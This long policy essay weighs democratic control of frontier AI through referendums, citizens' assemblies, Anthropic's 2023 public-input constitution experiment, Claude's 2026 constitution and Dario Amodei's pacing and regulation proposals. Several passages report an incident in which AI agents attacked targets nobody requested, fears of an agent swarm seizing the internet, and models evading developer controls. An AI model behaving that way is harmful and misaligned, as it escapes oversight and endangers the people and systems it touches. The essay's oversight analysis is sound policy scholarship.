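Swiss referendums are the closest thing to a direct test of whether voters prefer pauses to bans. On the same day in September 1990, 54.5% of voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants and 53% rejected a plan to abandon nuclear power. Votes on genetic engineering followed the same pattern. In June 1998, two-thirds rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified crops, after drug companies and scientists warned that it would cripple medical research. In November 2005, a narrower proposal for a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops passed with 55.7% of the vote and won a majority in every canton. Parliament has kept extending the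 moratorium since.

This fits the American polls on AI well. A moratorium on recursive self-improvement that left medical AI alone would have a decent chance of passing in many democracies, though a permanent ban on AGI would probably lose in most of them. The Swiss example should also comfort people who share Lovely's view, because a temporary measure that voters like can last for decades.

A country that refused AGI would still live with the effects of other countries' AGI, which counts against all these precedents. Austria's decision to refuse its own reactor took effect because the plant stood on Austrian soil, and the country could buy electricity elsewhere.

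### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (23 September 2026). The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start with the heads of the leading labs, who now say they want to slow down but can't do so alone. The companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China, and American labs and officials argue against binding rules mainly by citing the fear of losing to China. Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, though most people would call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch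 a stag only if everyone stays at their post, and a hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a poor meal and ruins the hunt. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only for fear that somebody else will go first.

If that is right, nobody needs a world government to force the labs to slow down. Each side needs assurance that its rivals are slowing down too, and Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. But the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival lab has little reason to trust the reports, and the Chinese government has even less. Landemore and Tang look to ordinary people from across the world for the credibility that the evaluators lack.

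There is a precedent for choosing such people. In 2021 the organizers of the Global Assembly on the climate held a lottery, weighted by population, to pick 100 places around the world. Local groups recruited candidates in each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age and education. A body like that has about 18 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. Judging by the opinion data, it would be less gloomy about AI than Americans are, and it might well choose a faster pace than American voters would.

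Its mandate would also differ from the one Lovely wants. An assembly that sets a pace assumes the technology is coming, although it could in theory set the pace at zero.

The plan depends heavily on governments preferring mutual restraint to racing. A government that expects the first self-improving AI to give it lasting military superiority would rather race, and assurance that its rival was holding back would only make cheating more attractive. It is also unclear whether an assembly could be independent of governments when some of its members would go home to police states. The members would need experts to explain the technology, and most people who understand frontier AI work or have worked for the labs.

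It is also unclear whether anyone would obey the assembly. The Global Assembly presented its declaration at the Glasgow climate summit, but no government had a duty to act on it. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. Landemore and Tang could reply that their assembly would work by exposing those who defect, not by giving orders, but exposure would embarrass a publicly traded company more than an army.

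The philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected to giving citizens' assemblies any real power, because everyone who wasn't picked must defer blindly to strangers they never elected. Ireland addressed this problem well by combining an assembly with a referendum. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion, and in 2018 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. But voters may still disagree with an assembly's proposals. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and on care, although an assembly had called for changes on both subjects. Lovely offered Amodei a referendum or a citizens' assembly as if either would do, but the two can produce opposite results.

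Panels of citizens have already discussed AI on a smaller scale. In November 2023, the British group Connected by Data brought together 11 people around the government's AI safety summit. They asked for a global governing body that included citizens and for a greater public role in British decisions. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium chose 60 people by lot to advise on Europe's approach to AI. They stressed human oversight and public education. Both panels were working on how to govern and use AI, so the fact that neither addressed banning AGI is little evidence of what members would have decided if asked.

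### The November midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress in elections held three weeks before Lovely's article. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) said the elections had favored candidates who backed AI regulation. The center itself wants regulation, but the result fits the surveys. It also suggests that supporting AI regulation no longer hurts politicians, even when the industry spends heavily on campaigns.

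Voters were choosing representatives, with the economy, the president and much else on their minds, so the result should not be read as a verdict on AGI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) considered the reasons for the Democrats' victory uncertain enough to ask 1,623 citizens about them in late November. Before the election, AI gave neither party an obvious advantage. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

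In the same poll of 2,140 adults, taken in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Some of them presumably wanted AGI stopped for good and others wanted an annual audit, but both groups could have voted for the same candidate in November.

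## Public input into Claude's rules

Lovely calls the exercise that Anthropic ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 "market research", and he is right that the Americans who took part had no power over the company. But he also writes that they met "to collectively update Claude's constitution", which gives Anthropic too much credit, because hardly anything they wrote reached Claude.

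The experiment depended on a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model produces two answers to the same prompt, a second model picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developers train the first model on many of these choices. The more common method uses ratings from paid workers, whose reasons nobody else can see. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written list is easier for the public to understand and debate, and the nonprofit CIP saw that the public could also write one.

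### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match them by race because the company's tools did not allow it.

They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the October 2023 blog post announcing the results, participants had to have discussed the subject with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, people were confused and submitted rambling, off-topic text. The filter was a sensible way to get usable rules, but it excluded anyone who had ignored AI so far, even if it might later greatly affect their job.

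Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so most of them probably did little more than the minimum. Polis doesn't let people reply to one another, and there was much less deliberation than in a citizens' assembly.

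CIP's staff moderated the statements alone, using criteria they had set with Anthropic. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity," for example, because models at that time could not report anything. This left 275 statements.

The researchers then looked for statements that people with different outlooks could agree on. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people in the raw data, according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group who agreed multiplied by the share of the second:

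$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid A) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B)$$

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, narrowly missing the cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller would score only 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it. This formula protects a sizeable minority quite well, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority".

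The protection has a drawback, because it removes whatever people disagree about. One rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. People need politics mainly to settle questions like that, and the public's constitution doesn't address them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

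The researchers also used Anthropic's constitution to limit the length of the public's. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the company's text and accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too, because they didn't know how a much longer list would affect training. The middle statement scored 0.70, so more than half of those that had survived moderation were excluded. Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

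### The public's model and Anthropic's

Anthropic trained two small models identically, except that one used the public's constitution and the other used the company's. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

The models were about equally capable. The public's model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' scores for harm differed slightly, but it is unclear which model did better because the paper calls the measure "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table.

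On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's text in all nine categories, with an especially large difference on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political surveys, however, the public's model seems to have declined more often to give an opinion.

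Huang and colleagues admit that none of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution. They also trained both models on the same set of prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles. Even so, after this experiment Anthropic can't excuse ignoring the public by saying that these rules made its model noticeably less useful, at least at the size it tested.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists the experiment among the "initial steps" toward democratic governance of AI. The next steps may be difficult without the companies' help. Early versions of the experiment's models answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses, and the researchers who ran it doubted that they could have trained the models without working closely with the people who invented the method. A parliament or charity that wanted to train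 a model on citizens' views would probably need those people too.

### One principle

Anthropic used the public's version of the constitution to train a research model that it did not sell. The experiment did not change Claude's constitution at the time. In its October 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude relied on a constitution "curated by Anthropic employees".

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models five months later, in March 2024. In its technical report, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company wrote that it had added one principle from its work on public input. Under that principle, Claude should be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the experiment.

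Dozens of the public's ideas had no counterpart in Anthropic's text, so adopting one is a modest result. The choice also suited the company. The public's model had improved most on the disability part of the stereotype test, and Anthropic credited the new principle with reducing bias. The report doesn't list the greater emphasis on objectivity as an addition, though Huang and colleagues considered it one of the biggest differences between the documents. Including this outcome would have strengthened Lovely's case, since "update" suggests that the participants revised the whole document.

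Anthropic has since replaced the list. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, explains at length what character and judgment Anthropic hopes Claude will have. *Governing AI through character* (Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 Anthropic texts, points out that the constitution doesn't present the 2023 experiment as a source of its authority. In May Anthropic described conversations with outsiders about Claude's moral formation and promised to test what it heard against its own research. It is now consulting a wider range of people, but their role is still only advisory.

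### Where "market research" comes from

Lovely took the phrase "market research" from *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025), which reviews an OpenAI program that gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. The article quotes Marci Harris, of the civic technology group Popvox, who argued at a conference in London that an exercise isn't democratic unless its result is binding, and that with nothing at stake it is only market research.

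The criticism also applies fairly well to Anthropic. OpenAI said its experiments were not binding, and Anthropic likewise presented its own as research, without promising to adopt what participants wrote. Anthropic did go further by training a model on the result and publishing the data, the code and a long list of its own questionable decisions.

In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The answers, such as more time to cook with one's mother, are touching and probably useful. But Anthropic asked only people who already used Claude, and it didn't invite them to write Claude's rules.

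Moats and Ganguly, whose phrase Lovely borrowed, argue that OpenAI's program rested on assumptions its teams seldom questioned, including that participation must work at a large scale, concern one general-purpose model, and end in abstract principles on which a representative sample agrees. Anthropic's experiment rested on much the same assumptions. Moats and Ganguly object that such a process involves asking people for solutions before finding out what their problems are.

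The researchers tried a different approach with a small group of teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quizzes. They had expected the teachers to complain about Western examples, but the teachers didn't mind them. One teacher worried that if schools across the country used the same system, students would learn to predict the questions. A vote on principles for chatbots would probably have missed this concern. One informal session shows that open questions can turn up surprises, but not how often they do.

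Moats and Ganguly add that if organizers leave the problem open, participants may decide that they "do not need it in their communities at all". Lovely doesn't quote this passage, though it is much closer to his main complaint than the remark about market research. But Moats and Ganguly mean that a community might turn down a tool, which is a smaller decision than whether anyone should build AGI.

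### Who chose the question

In a consultation, people give their views and somebody else decides. In a binding process, the organizer has to carry out the result even when it is unwelcome. Setting the agenda is a separate power, since whoever chooses the question can keep some answers from coming up. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz similarly argued in 1962 that one way to hold power is to confine public debate to safe issues.

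The participants in 2023 had some of each kind of influence, as a list of the decisions shows.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Anthropic and CIP |
| What to ask about | Anthropic and CIP |
| Which rules to propose | Mostly the participants |
| Which proposals to remove | CIP's moderators |
| How much agreement a rule needed | The researchers |
| Which rules had that much agreement | The participants |
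| Which rules to put into the released Claude | Anthropic |
| Whether to build Claude | Anthropic, before the experiment |

The vote was close to binding for the research model, because the researchers trained that model on whatever passed, but it was a consultation for the Claude that customers used.

The participants had real control over the agenda, but only on the subject of how a chatbot should behave. They could propose any rule they liked, including one that AI should be an ordained minister. But every rule had to begin "Choose the response that...", and no rule in that form could oppose building the chatbot. The format therefore excluded Lovely's question without anyone having to suppress it. Anthropic had a technical reason for the format, and researchers studying how to train chatbots have no duty to reopen whether chatbots should exist. The omission becomes a problem only if the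 company presents such a study as evidence that the public has a say over AI.

Harris's test is a little too strict. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the kind of vote Lovely recommends, was not legally binding. It took effect because the government had promised in advance to implement the result, and breaking that promise would have been politically ruinous. Anthropic could make a similar promise about a future panel, or commit to explaining each refusal in public, so that refusing would at least have some consequence for the company.

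### What Amodei told Patel

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei who should decide what goes into an AI's constitution. Patel noted that real constitutions have a settled procedure for changes, whereas people at Anthropic write Claude's and can change it at any time, even though it will guide systems that much of the economy may depend on.

Amodei answered that there were perhaps three "loops" for improving an AI constitution. In the smallest, Anthropic trains a model, is unhappy with it, and edits the text. In the next, several companies publish constitutions, outsiders compare them, and the criticism creates "a soft incentive" to copy the best parts. The widest loop brings in the rest of society. His example was the 2023 experiment, in which he said Anthropic had gone to the public "to basically poll people" and had then "incorporated some of those changes", though the company's own report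 mentions one such change. He thought the experiment would be harder to repeat with the new constitution, because a document built on principles has to be more coherent than a list of dos and don'ts.

Amodei then raised the possibility of input from representative government, which he called a "crazy idea". Lovely quotes this and the caveat about slow legislatures but leaves out what came next. Amodei went on to describe a law requiring every AI's constitution to begin with the same section, which would take precedence over anything the company added. He rejected the idea almost at once as "too rigid", then wondered whether a "much less heavy-handed version" might work. He concluded that the right answer had to be some mix of all three loops, and that the difficulty was getting the proportions right.

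The missing lines help Amodei's case in one way, by suggesting that he had considered sharing control. He brought up the idea of a required section without prompting, and such a section would give elected governments binding authority over part of the text, which is much more than input.

But they also make his caveat less reassuring. The part that Lovely quotes suggests that Amodei would welcome lawmakers once they could act quickly. He objected to the required section because he found it too rigid, though, and he would presumably still object if a legislature could pass it in a week. Earlier in the interview, he called a Tennessee bill against training AI to give emotional support "dumb" and said that whoever wrote it probably had little idea what the models could do. He may well be right about the bill, but anybody who accepts democratic control of AI has to accept that legislatures will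 sometimes pass laws that AI companies think are dumb.

His second loop also has little to do with democracy. Patel liked it and compared it to the libertarian idea of competing cities, where each city has its own rules and people choose where to live. Such competition gives influence to customers and well-placed critics, but customers lose that influence if every company makes the same choice.

### Anthropic's own tests of legitimacy

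The 2026 constitution contains a standard for judging this. Askell and colleagues share the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could free rulers from needing soldiers and officials. They therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse. They say it should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

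To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether somebody is gaining or using it by methods that people widely recognize as fair, whether elections, courts, a free press or other institutions can check it, and whether the person is acting openly. Askell and colleagues wrote these questions for judging requests such as one for help rigging an election. But deciding how a widely used AI behaves is also a kind of power, so it is reasonable to ask the same questions of the people who write the constitution.

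Anthropic passes the process test as written, because the test's first example of a fair method is "building better products", and that is how the company came to write rules for the AI that so many people use. A critic could fairly reply that Anthropic wrote the test itself, in terms it was bound to meet.

The group that worked on the text was also narrow. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with Joe Carlsmith and other colleagues, and several Claude models contributed drafts. Vulpe and colleagues describe the people acknowledged in the text as mostly company staff, plus specialists in law, philosophy, AI safety and religion. They also cite a comparison of Claude's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of northern Europeans and English speakers, and on many questions they fell outside the range of every population surveyed.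 The text's values are evidently not an average of the world's, though expert authors may have produced a better text than 1,002 members of the public would have.

Anthropic does worst on accountability. Journalists can criticize the constitution, courts can hear cases about what Claude does, and Askell and colleagues accept that the company must comply with government regulation, but nobody outside Anthropic can amend the text. If Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say". Anthropic has a decent reason for this at present, because someone has to be able to correct a faulty model, and a company can do so faster than a committee of the public. That reason applies better to emergencies than to the choice of Claude's values, which Anthropic spent months writing.

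Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, left open whether outsiders who examine the document will ever have "meaningful authority" to change it. Vulpe and colleagues are more definite, writing that public participation in 2023 changed "the inputs but not the architecture of authority", and that the 2026 text lets Claude exercise judgment while Anthropic keeps control of the rules. They relied on published documents, which establish that no outsider has a formal right to be heard but can't show how much outsiders influence the company in private.

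Anthropic does much better on transparency. It published the whole constitution, lets anyone reuse it, and promises to report where Claude's behavior departs from it. But the document covers the general-purpose models that Anthropic offers to customers, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Readers therefore can't assume that it governs a model Anthropic uses only internally, perhaps to help build the next Claude, which is the use that worries Lovely most. Amendments can also be easy to miss. Vulpe and colleagues compared two editions and found a small one, a new line saying that the preface and acknowledgments were not part of the official constitution.

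Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider whether "most relevant stakeholders" would be likely to endorse a use of power. Anthropic could find out what the public thinks of the company's own use of power. The current constitution is too long and too closely argued for 1,000 people to rewrite on Polis, but they could vote on individual sentences, starting with the one about who gets the final say.

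## Amodei's proposals for laws and for slowing AI

Lovely's charge that Amodei treats a role for elected governments as a "nice-to-have" combines international oversight of AI with national laws, which Amodei has kept separate. When he told CBS that joint governance would be "the work of years", he was talking about several countries overseeing AI together. He has pushed for national laws with much more urgency, and has asked Congress for binding ones since June. But a company can urgently seek a law that doesn't constrain its biggest decisions, so the charge depends on what his proposed laws would allow anyone to stop.

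### Treating models like aircraft

Amodei published his first plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst risks. He thought their form had become clear with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed security experts.

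His new example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks, with protections against officials using it to favor or punish particular companies.

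Congress would pass the law, and officials would then decide each case. Democracies regulate most dangerous products this way, and few people call the FAA undemocratic just because voters don't certify each airliner. But the FAA decides only whether a particular aircraft is safe, not whether the country should have aviation. The June plan is limited in the same way, since it applies mainly at release, when the company has already built the model and may be using it internally.

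Amodei conceded that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He didn't describe any, writing, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

### Pacing the frontier

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

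His plan had three steps. In the first, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, about as much access as an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is too generous for now, because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't end the arrangement.

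In the second step, which Amodei called "Democratic Coordination", AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". "Democratic" refers to where the companies are, so the step is further from Lovely's demand than its name suggests. Governments would help mainly with coordination that is legally difficult, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

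Under Amodei's plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan would not stop all work at a certain level of danger. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Lovely quotes this essay on society's need for a say but leaves out the second half of the sentence, where Amodei says that pacing would allow "more time for the necessary public deliberations". Slowing down therefore has a democratic purpose as well as a technical one, though the deliberations would still be about how people use AI.

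### A speed limit

On 30 November, four days after Lovely's article, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also described a bigger role for governments in the second step of his September plan. Instead of only helping companies coordinate, democratic governments would "work together" with industry "to govern the pace of AI".

The principles go well beyond Amodei's June plan, which would not have let a regulator stop a model from being trained. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block training as well as release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and set capability thresholds. A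 company couldn't train or deploy a model beyond those thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could "increase it substantially". Congress would establish the wait, and officials would then have real control over the pace.

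Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh lists other voluntary steps: the company put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

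Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14-day wait almost worthless. He had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He supposed that Anthropic might lose control of its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then delay the catastrophe by only 84 days.

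The figure of six generations is a guess, but the wait also looks short by Amodei's own standard of an extra year or two. Anthropic would need 26 new models to gain a year with a 14-day wait for each, or four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days. It would need even more in practice, because the previous model can keep helping with research while the new one waits.

Only the legal wait, therefore, could give Amodei roughly the time he wants. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals have to do the same. That fits Amodei's belief that a company stopping alone achieves little, but it means his plan depends on legislation, where Anthropic's record is mixed.

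### Anthropic and the lawmakers

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes, including a much narrower power for the state to act before harm occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not firmly endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill. Amodei still says his feelings about it are "mixed".

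Anthropic was more helpful to regulators in 2025. Republicans in Congress wanted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, and Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. It was slower to support New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, but Anthropic supported it by the time the governor signed it in December. Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic helped pass.

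He describes all three as transparency laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers, a news site about payments. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These laws are useful and give the public information it would not otherwise have, but they would do much less to stop a company from training a model.

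In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. A rival group, Leading the Future, had by then raised about $125 million, partly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In the June essay, Amodei thanked Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found Public First, for comments on drafts. He also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses.

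The same month, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a commitment, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Time reported that the company would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

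Amodei gave a more technical reason for flexibility in a footnote to the June essay. He had found that when Anthropic wrote itself a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, while the list omitted some of the biggest risks. He added that a company can change a voluntary framework, "but this is much harder with legislation", though anyone relying on Anthropic's promise to pause would have preferred that promise to be hard to change.

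### The draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing. The bill would also override some state laws.

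The figures resemble those in California's SB 53, as Politico noted, but SB 53 uses them to help define the catastrophes that developers must plan for and report on, while the draft uses them to define when the government may act. The word "imminent" in the draft makes the grounds for action harder to establish. A model that helps build a dangerous successor over a year might never pose an imminent risk itself. Automated research, one of the four areas in the June plan, is also missing from the reported grounds for blocking a model, although an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's June proposals.

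The AI companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and a strict agency could lose its next job to a lenient one.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. It seemed to him that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety.

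Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that congressional staff had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, that the text didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to have been put into legal language. The last point is fair for the ideas in the September essay, but it doesn't explain why the draft omits the research category, which Amodei had proposed in June. Mowshowitz replied that even an opening offer shows what a company would accept.

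Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six weeks later, Amodei's public principles were far stronger. He now wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

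### An interested party

Amodei's defenders can reasonably call this democratic engagement. Companies, unions and churches propose laws, and elected legislators can reject them. Amodei has published most of his proposals, and they would bind Anthropic too. Even the draft bill partly supports this view, because journalists exposed it, critics attacked it and the company promised changes. Amodei wrote that public concern about AI "constitutes democratic accountability working as it should".

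Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, takes the opposite view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and expected a potential market worth $30 trillion. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would stay ahead. Karpf thinks society should stop trusting Amodei with so much power, even if his worries are sincere.

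Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the November steps were announced. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the voluntary limits to hurt the business much.

The writer Mike Brock has a different complaint, about Amodei's idea of politics. At Davos in January, Amodei predicted that ideology "will not survive the nature of this technology", and that support for wage insurance, retraining and income support would become universal because everyone would see the need. Brock (2026), in *The Post-Ideological Pose*, objects that facts about a technology can't settle how people should live together. This is close to Lovely's concern, because if events will make everyone agree in the end, it hardly matters who votes beforehand.

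The confidential draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's interests shape its proposals, because the company asked for less in private than Amodei had asked for in public. The best evidence against this view is the November principles' proposal for a regulator that could block training. Such a regulator could seriously damage Anthropic, and no company would propose one just to protect its lead. Still, Amodei risks little by proposing strict rules that he doesn't expect Congress to pass. The measures Anthropic's lobbyists support when a bill is close to a vote will be better evidence.

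### Dates

Congress has so far passed little. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is a fair description of the response in Washington, but it is too broad overall, since Altman and Musk had both responded favorably to the September essay. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans are following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could still veto their bills.

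Amodei's forecasts leave little time. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June he thought it would probably arrive if AI kept improving at the same rate for another year or two. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a more alarming update on 10 November. Its forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

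The table lists these forecasts alongside the political calendar. Its date for joint governance is only an illustration, based on the history of the international atomic energy agency. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. If joint governance of AI took as long, counting from Amodei's interview in September, it would begin in spring 2030.

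| Date | Forecasts and plans for AI | Laws and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Earliest date for powerful AI in Amodei's January estimate; earliest training date for Anthropic's next model | New York and Illinois laws take effect; the new Congress meets |
| March–September 2027 | Period in which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet | No federal testing law yet |
| During 2027 | AI replaces the best AI researchers, according to the AI Futures Project | |
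| 2028 | End of the one-to-two-year periods in Amodei's January and June estimates | Annual audits begin in Illinois |
| January 2029 | | The next president takes office |
| Spring 2030 | | Joint governance, at the speed of the atomic energy agency |

If the forecasts are right, the Illinois auditors will start work after AI has overtaken the best AI researchers. A president willing to sign Amodei's principles into law might not take office until a year after that, though Trump could change his mind sooner. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has already recommended steps similar to using embedded evaluators.

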